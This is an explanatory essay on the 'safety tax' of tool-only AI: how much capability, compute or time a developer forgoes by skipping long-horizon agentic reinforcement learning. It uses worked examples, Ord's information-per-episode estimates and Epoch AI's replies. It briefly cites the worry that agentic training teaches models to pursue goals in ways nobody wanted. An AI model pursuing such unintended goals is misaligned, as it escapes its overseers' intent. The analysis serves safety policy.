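# How the cost of agentic training sets the safety tax of tool-only AI

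## What is the safety tax of tool-only AI, and what exactly would a developer give up?

Tool-only AI answers, predicts or drafts on request, while people choose the goals and carry out the actions. Its developers leave out long-horizon agentic reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model works through many-step tasks and is rewarded for the final outcome. People who favor tool-only AI worry that this stage teaches a model to pursue goals, and that a capable model may pursue them in ways nobody wanted. The developers of the strongest systems use this training, so a developer who leaves it out can expect to end up with a weaker model, or to spend more money or time to keep up. This loss of capability, money or time is the safety tax of tool-only AI.

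Its size depends on what the missing stage does for a model that has already gone through all the others.

### One software bug, followed through training

Suppose a user reports that a date function in an open-source library gives the wrong weekday in leap years. Someone must find the faulty file, change the code and check that the change works. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 such reports from real projects on GitHub, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the relevant tests. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is convenient to follow because it took a single model through most of the available kinds of training on this task.

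Yang and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5-72B-Base, a model straight from pretraining. In pretraining, developers adjust a model to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge, fixed body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as behavior cloning on static data, in which the model imitates whatever people wrote. Given the leap-year report, a base model may continue with a fix or with a second user's complaint about the same bug, since both appear on GitHub. Yang and colleagues then trained their model the same way on about 150 billion more tokens, built from GitHub issues and code changes with synthetic material mixed in. All of this is passive training, in which a model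 learns to predict a fixed body of data and never receives the results of its own attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning came next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Yang and colleagues used worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, an earlier model that reasons at length before it answers. After this stage, the model reliably responds to the leap-year report with an analysis and a patch (a proposed change to the code).

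In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that earn reward more likely. Yang and colleagues sampled ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems. For each attempt, the model received the bug report and the contents of the relevant files, then wrote out its reasoning and a patch. The reward was 1 if the patch passed every test and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If three attempts in ten pass, the average is 0.3, so the passing attempts get a weight of +0.7 and become more likely, while the failures get −0.3 and become less likely. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. They therefore at first set aside any problem with a pass@16 of zero, meaning that none of 16 sampled attempts was correct. This training counts as reasoning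 RL, the method developers use on mathematics problems, because the model gives a single self-contained answer that can be checked.

An agent would go about the same bug differently. It opens files, runs the failing code, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the error, tries again and decides for itself when to stop. The full record of such an attempt, with the model's text, its actions and the environment's replies, is a trajectory, and it can run to hundreds of steps. Zhang and colleagues put the contrast with single-answer RL in terms of what each method maximizes. In simplified notation, the two objectives are

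$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(a)\big], \qquad J_{\text{agentic}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

On the left, the model π with parameters θ gives one answer *a*, collects the reward *r*, and the episode ends. On the right, it produces a trajectory τ of *T* steps. At each step it takes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* in a situation *s<sub>t</sub>* that it only partly observes, and the action may change the situation. The method adds up the rewards, using a factor γ slightly below 1 to give later ones a little less weight. In long-horizon agentic RL, most of these rewards are zero because the reward comes at the end.

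This makes the method hard to use. If a session of a hundred steps ends in a passing test, a single number scores all hundred actions, including the pointless ones. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Yang and colleagues cite reports that training often becomes unstable or collapses once sessions exceed a few dozen steps, and that agents trained from a generic base model get stuck repeating the same actions.

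Yang and colleagues did not use long-horizon agentic RL. They fine-tuned their model to learn agentic behavior by imitating about 5,000 publicly available trajectories, and the resulting agent fixed 48.6% of the bugs at the first attempt. Without those trajectories, the same model fixed 48.0%, about the same as the agent, in a fixed workflow of finding the file, writing one patch and writing one test. It reached 60.4% when the workflow generated 40 patches and 40 tests per bug and picked the patch that did best. Nobody tried adding long-horizon agentic RL in this case, so its effect is unknown.

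### Not training an agent and not deploying one

The distinction between tools and agents is older than language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticized a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI for overlooking it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to take it, change the settings or ignore it. Conceptually, he wrote, a tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter given the existing data, then summarizes the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the harmless second step of summarizing, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this.

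On that picture, a developer gives up very little by building only tools. The difficult step is calculating which action to take, which tools and agents both do, and the user loses only the time it takes to read the advice and act on it. But a language model learns that step in training rather than having it programmed, and it may become good at it largely by taking many actions and seeing what follows. Karnofsky's tool also takes its data as fixed, and if it needs more, it recommends collecting more. Passive training fits that description, but agentic RL doesn't, because the model generates its data by acting.

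Discussions of tool AI tend to conflate two restrictions. The first is on training and rules out long-horizon agentic RL. The second is on deployment and limits the finished system to giving advice, while people approve and carry out the actions. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes the tool proposal as combining both, with a system that learns only from supervised or unsupervised data and cannot act on the world. He argues that such systems will lose to agents. Other proposals restrict only what the finished system is. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability, and puts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, among the less problematic ones because it is narrow and easy to control. A rule about training methods would have covered AlphaGo, because it was trained partly by RL on whole games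 with reward for winning.

A developer can adopt either restraint without the other. A laboratory could put a model through months of agentic RL and then sell it purely as an adviser, keeping whatever ability the training gave and losing only the convenience of automatic execution. Conversely, the Kimi-Dev agent acts over many turns although Yang and colleagues never gave it agentic RL. Tool-only AI, as used here, is subject to both restraints. The deployment restraint mostly takes up people's time, while the training restraint may make the model less capable, and its effect is much harder to estimate.

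### A ladder of restraint

A developer who forgoes long-horizon agentic RL still has many choices about which other training stages to use. These options can be ordered so that each one includes every stage in the option before it.

| Rung | What the developer adds | What the model does with the bug report | Tool-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | Passive training | Continues it as text, sometimes with a fix | Yes |
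| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitation of good answers | Writes a patch on request | Yes |
| Reasoning RL | Reward for single, checkable answers | Reasons at length and writes patches that pass more often | Yes |
| Imitation of agents' trajectories | Fine-tuning on records of other agents at work | Can plan and revise a fix over many turns | Yes, if people carry out the actions; a borderline case |
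| Long-horizon agentic RL | Reward for the outcome of its own many-step attempts | Gets better at debugging through its own debugging sessions | No |

A tool-only developer may use RL from human feedback. It rewards the single responses that people prefer, so it has the same one-answer form as reasoning RL.

The tax differs enormously between rungs. A developer who stopped at the base model would have a product that most customers could hardly use. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, writing from OpenAI, reports that people significantly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the base model GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT had gone through fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, and Leike guessed that the whole effort had cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The tool-only restraint does not require developers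 to give up this gain, so the tax worth working out is the one on the last step, from the best model the restraint allows to the best model without it.

The line between allowed and disallowed training is a little awkward to draw. A developer who imitates trajectories runs no agentic RL, but somebody else may well have used it to make the agent that produced them, and the habits that the restraint was meant to keep out may be copied along with the skills. The supply of trajectories also depends on other laboratories continuing to build agents. Under an agreement that bound everyone, good new trajectories would become scarce, and imitation would be worth less. Imitation can also begin before fine-tuning. Of the 150 billion tokens in Kimi-Dev's extra passive training, about 80 billion, counting repetitions, were synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents interacting with an environment.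 The training method was still ordinary next-token prediction, so a developer who wanted to keep agentic behavior out altogether would have to restrict the data as well, which would raise the safety tax.

### Measuring the tax

"Safety tax" is another name for "alignment tax," according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *alignment tax*. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces that term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the gap the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2017 page *aligning adds time* had described it as a delay. Yudkowsky expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project with the same ideas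 and similar computing resources that cut every corner. According to the Forum page, Christiano saw two possible responses, which were to find ways to get developers to pay the tax or to do research that reduces it.

Early measurements suggested that the safety tax could be small or even negative. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a 2022 blog post, collects two of them. OpenAI undid most of the damage that RL from human feedback did to benchmark scores, and Anthropic found that the same method hurt small models badly but improved its models of 13 and 52 billion parameters on a range of tests. The post also gives the skeptic's answer, that a method which provides little real safety is no guide to the size of the safety tax. The results are also hard to apply to tool-only AI, because they measure what a model loses when developers add a stage of training, whereas a tool-only developer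 leaves out a stage whose whole purpose is to make models more capable.

Three measures of the loss are useful. The capability gap is the difference in performance at equal training compute. The compute multiplier is how many times more training compute the restrained method needs to reach the same capability. The lag is how much later the restrained developer reaches that capability than the unrestrained frontier does. These correspond roughly to competitiveness on performance, cost and date, which *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates because different ones matter in different contests. In a race where the first project over some threshold takes everything, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives a hundred days late.

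An invented example shows how the three are related. Two laboratories each have 100 units of training compute, and their models are scored on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Every doubling of passive training adds 3 points. (Both laboratories also use the less compute-intensive stages that the restraint allows, but the example ignores the compute those take.) The unrestrained laboratory uses 80 units for passive training, which brings its model to 53 points, and 20 for long-horizon agentic RL, which raises the score to 60. The tool-only laboratory uses all 100 units for passive training, a quarter more than its rival. That is about a third of a doubling, so its model reaches 54.

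The capability gap is 6 points. Making it up by passive training alone would take two more doublings, or 400 units, so the compute multiplier is 4. If both kinds of model improve by 12 points a year, the lag is six months. With *g* for the gap, *s* for the points per doubling and *v* for the points per year,

$$\text{multiplier}=2^{g/s}, \qquad \text{lag}=g/v.$$

The compute needed to close the same gap can therefore vary widely. If passive training yielded only 1 point per doubling, closing a 6-point gap would take 64 times the compute, and if its returns stopped below 60, no amount of compute would close the gap. The formula for the lag assumes that the two laboratories improve at the same pace, which they may not. A single index also might not show that a model is equally good at answering questions but far behind on week-long projects.

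Leike prefers to measure the tax as the extra compute spent running a model, rather than training it. If a safer model has to answer everything twice and keep the better answer to match its rival, the tax is 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily. But for AI that does alignment research, which has no rival product to beat, he thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

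The safety tax depends partly on how much agentic training yields for the compute it uses. In the example, 20 units of agentic RL added 7 points, while the tool-only laboratory could gain only 1 point from the same compute. If those 7 points had required 50 units, the unrestrained laboratory would have had only 50 left for passive training and would have finished at 58. The gap would have shrunk to 4 points, the multiplier to about 2.5 and the lag to four months, because giving up a method that uses more compute frees more for other training.

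The other question is whether agentic training gives a model new abilities or mostly elicits them, making the model reliably use abilities it already has. Kimi-Dev rose from 48.0% to 60.4% without further training, because the right patch was often among the 40 it sampled and its own tests helped to pick it out. If agentic RL mostly does something similar, a tool-only developer can hope to recover much of the gain through more sampling and better selection, though by Leike's reckoning 40 patches in place of one is already a tax of 3,900%. If agentic RL builds abilities that no practical amount of sampling would turn up, passive training needs another way to produce them, and there may not be one. Elicitation would be easier on the tool-only developer's budget, but it would also weaken the case for restraint, since about 5,000 trajectories were enough to turn Kimi-Dev into an agent and anyone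 with a copy of a capable tool could try the same.

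## How much does agentic training cost compared with passive training?

Passive training is cheap partly because people have already written the text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human-written data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. Imitating people also can't teach a model what nobody knows yet, such as a new theorem. Silver and Sutton want agents to generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Such data improve as the agent does, whereas any fixed recipe for synthetic data soon falls behind.

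Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker, and AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Passive training has kept improving despite a shortage of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, in response to a similar release by OpenAI, and the loss falls at both companies. This is evidence against the idea that passive training had little room left to improve by 2025. It doesn't refute Silver and Sutton's claim about the supply of text, because better methods and more compute also lower the loss.

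Silver and Sutton do not estimate the cost of learning from experience, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, he calculates that a model can learn only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information from an hour of RL as from an hour of pretraining. Silver and Sutton could still be right that agents can produce as much data as anyone wants, but each bit of information from it would be very expensive.

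### One bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and then receives the real one. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 different tokens, so the real token provides about 16 bits to a model that treats them all as equally likely, and about 11 bits to one that accounts for how common each token is. A well-trained model also predicts from the preceding text, so it gains less. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, which can store about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, and that it learned from about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, which works out to about 3 bits of storage per token.

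In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes out a whole attempt, called an episode, and then receives one verdict. If it succeeds at a rate *p*, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 only when the model succeeds half the time. For the leap-year bug that three attempts in ten fix, it is 0.88. If every attempt fails, it is zero.

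The verdict has to pay for all the tokens in the episode. With *L* tokens, RL offers *H*(*p*)/*L* bits per token against 3 in pretraining, so pretraining offers more by a factor of

$$R=\frac{3L}{H(p)}.$$

Ord considers two lengths. Ten thousand tokens is about right for reasoning RL in its first years: DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 on each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. A million tokens is his guess for agents. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, let OpenAI's model o3 read and write about 16 million tokens per task in one test suite, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord supposes that perhaps a million of those tokens were output. Putting both lengths into the formula gives these values of *R*:

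| Tokens per episode | Model succeeds 50% of the time | 10% or 90% | 1% or 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 64,000 | 370,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6.4 million | 37 million |

Ord works in orders of magnitude, so his "millionth" and the table's 3 million are the same estimate. The last column matters for commercial products because many uses require a model to succeed more than 99% of the time. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time needs about twelve episodes to receive one bit of information.

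A tool-only developer may use reasoning RL, so it also pays the prices in the top row. It avoids only those in the bottom row, which are a hundred times higher.

### What a bit is worth

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. He also discusses partial credit. If 20 tests check a bug fix and the reward is the number that pass, there are 21 possible scores, which carry at most 4.4 bits. That would reduce the 3 million in the table to about 700,000. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from it.

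There may be more to gain from the environment's replies. A long debugging session is full of error messages and test logs, and RL that rewards only the outcome doesn't train the model to predict them. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent should learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. An agent that did this could learn something from every token of every reply, much as it does in pretraining. (A developer could also train a model to predict the replies in old records, which would be passive training.)

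Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is, as Ord puts it, on the level of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt worked. AlphaProof reached the level of an olympiad medalist, yet at one bit each, its hundred million proofs carry only as much information as 33 million tokens of text, or a few hundred books. Failed attempts would add to that, perhaps several times over, but a model trained on just a few thousand books would be very unlikely to reach that level. A ratio of 30,000 in bits could therefore be a much smaller ratio in ability, at least in the subject that the developer trains on.

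Ord suspects that the missing information makes models' skills narrower. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining gave models thousands of skills that nobody had aimed for, and he expects fewer such skills from RL. But Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in passing in the interview *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that generalization from RL is already visible in practice. If Ord is right, a tool-only developer would fall behind mainly in the subjects its rivals train on with RL, such as software engineering.

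### A constant factor is not a slope

There is a further problem with using *R* to predict how RL will scale. Suppose performance *P* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute *C*, gaining *b* points for every tenfold increase, and suppose that RL needs *k* times as much compute as pretraining for any given result. Then

$$P=a+b\log_{10}\frac{C}{k}=(a-b\log_{10}k)+b\log_{10}C.$$

The factor *k* shifts the line to the right without changing its slope. A developer needs *k* times as much compute to reach a given score, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds *b* points. Even a *k* of 30,000 would therefore not show that RL gains less than pretraining from each further tenfold increase.

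The slope is lower only if RL becomes less informative as training goes on, which happens if episodes get longer. Suppose episode length grows in proportion to the number of training steps taken so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute gives only ten times the steps. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is half what it would be with episodes of fixed length.

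This makes the information argument weaker against reasoning RL than against long-horizon agentic RL. A developer who trains on mathematics can cap the length of the answers, but one who wants agents to go from hour-long tasks to month-long ones needs longer episodes, unless the agents learn to do more with each token. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who says that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

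### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord's second estimate is empirical. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts showing accuracy on the AIME rising with RL compute and with inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had removed the numbers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord judged from the spacing that each axis covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much compute.

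Ord's figure of 10,000 is a round number. A rise from 33% to 66% took two tenfold increases in compute, and at that rate a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times. Ord's figure is the right order of magnitude for these charts, but a small error in reading a slope produces a large error in the compute estimate.

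He also compared models. By his estimate, o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. Half the slope predicts this, since 3 is roughly the square root of 10. GPT-5 beat o3 by a similar margin on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), which Ord says would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI had not published GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

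To bring in pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that multiplying training compute by 100 is worth about as much as multiplying inference by 1,000. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, then

$$10^2\ \text{(pretraining)}\;\approx\;10^3\ \text{(inference)}\;\approx\;10^6\ \text{(RL)}.$$

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. At the estimated slope, a third of pretraining's, RL would need a million times more compute for the same improvement. Longer episodes could explain a slope half that of pretraining, but not a third, so something else would also have to be making RL less efficient.

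Ord thinks laboratories use so much RL, despite how badly it scales, because they started with almost none. If RL compute is a fraction *r* of pretraining compute, then multiplying it by ten multiplies the total by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*). When *r* is 1%, as it may have been for o1, the total rises by 9%. When *r* is 10%, it rises by 82%. When RL and pretraining compute are equal, the total is multiplied by 5.5. A chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed at the launch of its model Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model had already reached equality. Ord expected the other leading companies to get there soon, and thought that after one more tenfold increase, RL could no longer be scaled up without a large rise in total compute.

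### Epoch AI's reply

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a reply to Ord from the research group Epoch AI, accepts that more inference is often more cost-effective than more RL for tasks that a model can already solve some of the time. But it advises taking Ord's figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt", because he estimated slopes from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the cost, and methods and training tasks have probably improved since.

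Epoch AI shows how much the method matters using RL scaling curves from Khatri and colleagues (2025), who compare a recipe called Scaled RL with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. On comparable benchmarks, Scaled RL's slope is more than twice GRPO's. Epoch AI acknowledges that these experiments don't give a corrected figure for the largest models, because they used far less compute than o1 or o3.

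They do show how much Ord's number depends on the training method. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Matching the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take a thousand times the RL compute instead of a million times. A laboratory could consider a thousandfold increase over some years, but a millionfold increase is infeasible, since Ord calculates that it would take five years of the world's electricity.

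Elsewhere, Epoch AI says that reasoning training, which combines fine-tuning and RL, likely has the higher marginal returns in current models. Ord could agree, because a method with a shallow slope can still have the higher marginal returns while developers have spent little on it. His complaint is about the returns after they have spent a lot.

The cost of running trained models is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost was still only about a third as much. Some of these savings should reach training too, because RL consists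 largely of a model generating text, and faster chips and software make each attempt cheaper.

Epoch AI concedes that RL also lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. This matters more to a tool-only developer than the disputed slope, because extra inference cannot replace RL on those tasks.

This evidence includes little long-horizon agentic RL. OpenAI's two training charts measure reasoning RL, since they use AIME problems, which each have a single checkable answer. SWE-bench is closer to agentic work, but Ord had to guess the RL compute there. He and Epoch AI are mostly arguing about the cost of reasoning RL, which the tool-only restraint allows.

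### Machines and waiting

Token counts understate the cost of agentic RL. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens at once. An agent has to generate its tokens one after another and wait whenever it runs a program or loads a web page. The machines that run those programs cost extra.

*ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these costs in training at the Chinese company Xiaomi. The agents needed ordinary processors to run code, paid access to web services, and further GPUs for models that judge the results. Every call to one of these holds up the attempt until the answer comes back. Halving the outside machines available to one training task made each action and each training step take longer. If too many calls fail, the whole run can fail.

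Much of the equipment also sat idle. In the coding tasks, the system reserved processors for each entire attempt, but the agent used them only 47% of the time on average. Another task used twelve models as judges, and their GPU utilization was below 3%. Demand came in bursts, with the number of calls varying up to a thousandfold over a training run. A developer who wants quick answers therefore has to pay for enough equipment to handle the peaks.

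Xiao and colleagues built a scheduler that assigns a machine for a single action and then releases it. It cut the external resources needed by up to 71.2% and made training steps up to 1.5 times faster. At 1.5 times the speed, a step takes a third less time, so in the best case at least a third of the original step was avoidable delay. Better engineering can evidently remove much of this cost, so the early figures for agentic RL probably overstate what it will cost once developers have had time to make their systems more efficient.

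Scheduling can't help when the task itself is slow. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, let a thousand agents work on it at once and reset every copy afterwards, but can't do this with a chemical plant or a negotiation with a real customer. Even where parallel attempts are possible, they don't solve the problem entirely, because RL works in rounds and each round uses the model that the previous one improved. If a task takes a week and training needs 500 rounds, training takes almost ten years, however many copies run in parallel.

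Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from slow signals like these. Their examples of reward include exam results, a user's resting heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials that can't be finished overnight. They count this delay as a safety benefit because it may naturally slow AI that improves itself. It also limits the unrestrained developer's lead. Agentic RL should cost least in software, where feedback is quick and copies are easy to make, and much more in work that depends on the physical world or on other people's time. A developer who imitates finished trajectories avoids the wait, because someone else has already waited for the results.

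### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

The labs know what they spend on each kind of training, and in 2026 they published more about their compute than before. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that all developers report three things, including compute allocation. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

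Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports it as safety's share within AI-led research. On either reading, the figures break down compute by the work's purpose or by who leads it, and they don't show RL separately.

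Other disclosures have the same gap. Kaplan's published loss curve describes models before RL, and he points out that the measure does not depend on the RL stage. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, without separating pretraining from RL. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic also said that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including RL.

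Even a separate figure for RL in the finished model would leave out most of the cost of developing that model. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a small fraction of what companies spend on research and development compute. For the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, the central estimate is 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%), and OpenAI's share is similar. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments, including RL recipes that didn't work.

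xAI did show RL separately in its Grok 4 chart, in a different color from pretraining, but the chart had one color for all RL. A tool-only developer would need to know how much of that was reasoning RL, which it could use too, and how much was long-horizon agentic RL.

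## If agentic training is expensive, is giving it up cheap?

Even if an hour of RL teaches a model much less than an hour of pretraining, a laboratory that skips RL and puts the money into pretraining could give up a lot of capability, because a method's cost is a poor guide to how much it contributes. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser. They valued each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the additional training compute that would have improved performance as much. According to Epoch AI, some of these techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at less than 1% of the cost. RL could be valuable too, even though it is expensive.

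### Capability from two kinds of compute

Let *K*(*P*, *R*) be the score, on a capability index, of a model trained with *P* units of compute for passive training and *R* units for RL. A developer with a budget *C* and no restraint chooses the split that gives the highest score, *K*\*. A developer without RL needs *M* times that budget to match it, where *M* is the compute multiplier:

$$K^{*}=\max_{P+R=C}K(P,R), \qquad K(MC,\,0)=K^{*}.$$

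For tool-only AI, *R* should include only long-horizon agentic RL, and *P* should include everything the restraint allows. But published experiments mostly treat all RL as one input.

Suppose that passive training adds *b* points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that RL takes a share ρ of the rival's budget and adds Δ points. The restrained developer has to find those Δ points through passive training, but also has the share ρ free to spend on it. Setting the two scores equal gives

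$$M=(1-\rho)\,10^{\Delta/b}.$$

The table uses invented numbers.

| RL's share of the budget | Points RL adds | Points per tenfold passive compute | Passive compute needed, as a multiple of the rival's passive compute | Compute multiplier *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models have improved by about 15 points a year on Epoch's capability index since April 2024. At that rate, 20 points would be about sixteen months of progress.

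In the first two rows, the rival spends the same amount on RL and gains the same 20 points from it. The restrained developer needs 90 times the budget in the first row, because passive training is a poor replacement for RL there, and less than three times in the second, because it is a good one. Giving up RL is cheap in the third row because RL adds very little. In the last row, RL takes five times as large a share of the budget as in the first, but the multiplier falls only from 90 to 50. With these returns, RL would have to take 99% of the budget before a developer could skip it at no loss.

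The price of RL does have an indirect effect, because developers buy less RL when it is expensive. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL adds 5 points. If the price rises tenfold, the same money buys a tenth as much RL, so the 20 points in the first row become 15 and the multiplier drops from 90 to 28. This saves the restrained developer a meaningful amount, but giving up RL is still expensive even when RL costs ten times as much.

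### Giving up the last unit or all of them

Ord's estimates concern the next tenfold increase in RL. A tool-only developer gives up the earlier increases too, and those cost much less.

At 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, four increases add 20 points. The last increase accounts for 90% of the compute but adds only 5 points, so a developer who skipped it would keep three quarters of the gain with a tenth of the compute. A cap on agentic RL could therefore carry a much smaller tax than a ban, if a capped amount were still safe.

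Spending patterns also contain some information about value. With the best split, the last unit of compute adds the same amount whichever kind of training it goes to, since otherwise the developer would move it. If a tenfold increase adds *b* points in passive training and *c* points in RL, this condition gives

$$\frac{R}{P}=\frac{c}{b}.$$

Ord estimated that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A developer who accepted this estimate should still put a quarter of its training compute into RL. xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4's compute was split equally between the two, which makes sense if a tenfold increase in either is worth the same. xAI may have misjudged. But putting a lot of compute into an inefficient method, if anything, suggests that the method adds something developers can't easily get elsewhere.

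Results from real models are close to the first two rows of the table. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other benchmarks and model pairs range from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate around 10. The reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute used.

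Part of that gain comes from thinking longer when answering. Epoch AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking and attributes about half the effect to training, which would mean that training alone contributed a factor of roughly 3. Mathematics improved a great deal, but about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

This is the value of reasoning RL, so a tool-only developer can get it too. It shows that spending a little on RL can replace spending a lot on pretraining, but it doesn't measure the safety tax of leaving out agentic RL.

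Epoch AI adds that very large multipliers may be fictional, because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude bigger than current ones. Synthetic data might fill the gap, but it would probably change how performance scales. Even a single tenfold increase can disappoint. Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that OpenAI made one with GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model.

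### Does a better base model make RL worth more?

The formula for *M* treats the points from RL as a fixed amount added on top of passive training. In practice they may depend on how good the base model is. If RL adds less to a better base model, the two kinds of training are substitutes, and the tax shrinks as pretraining improves. If RL adds more, they are complements, and the tax grows. In symbols, complementarity means

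$$\frac{\partial^2 K}{\partial P\,\partial R}>0.$$

To find out which it is, researchers have to vary both inputs dozens of times, and nobody can afford to do that with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did it with small models that play chess.

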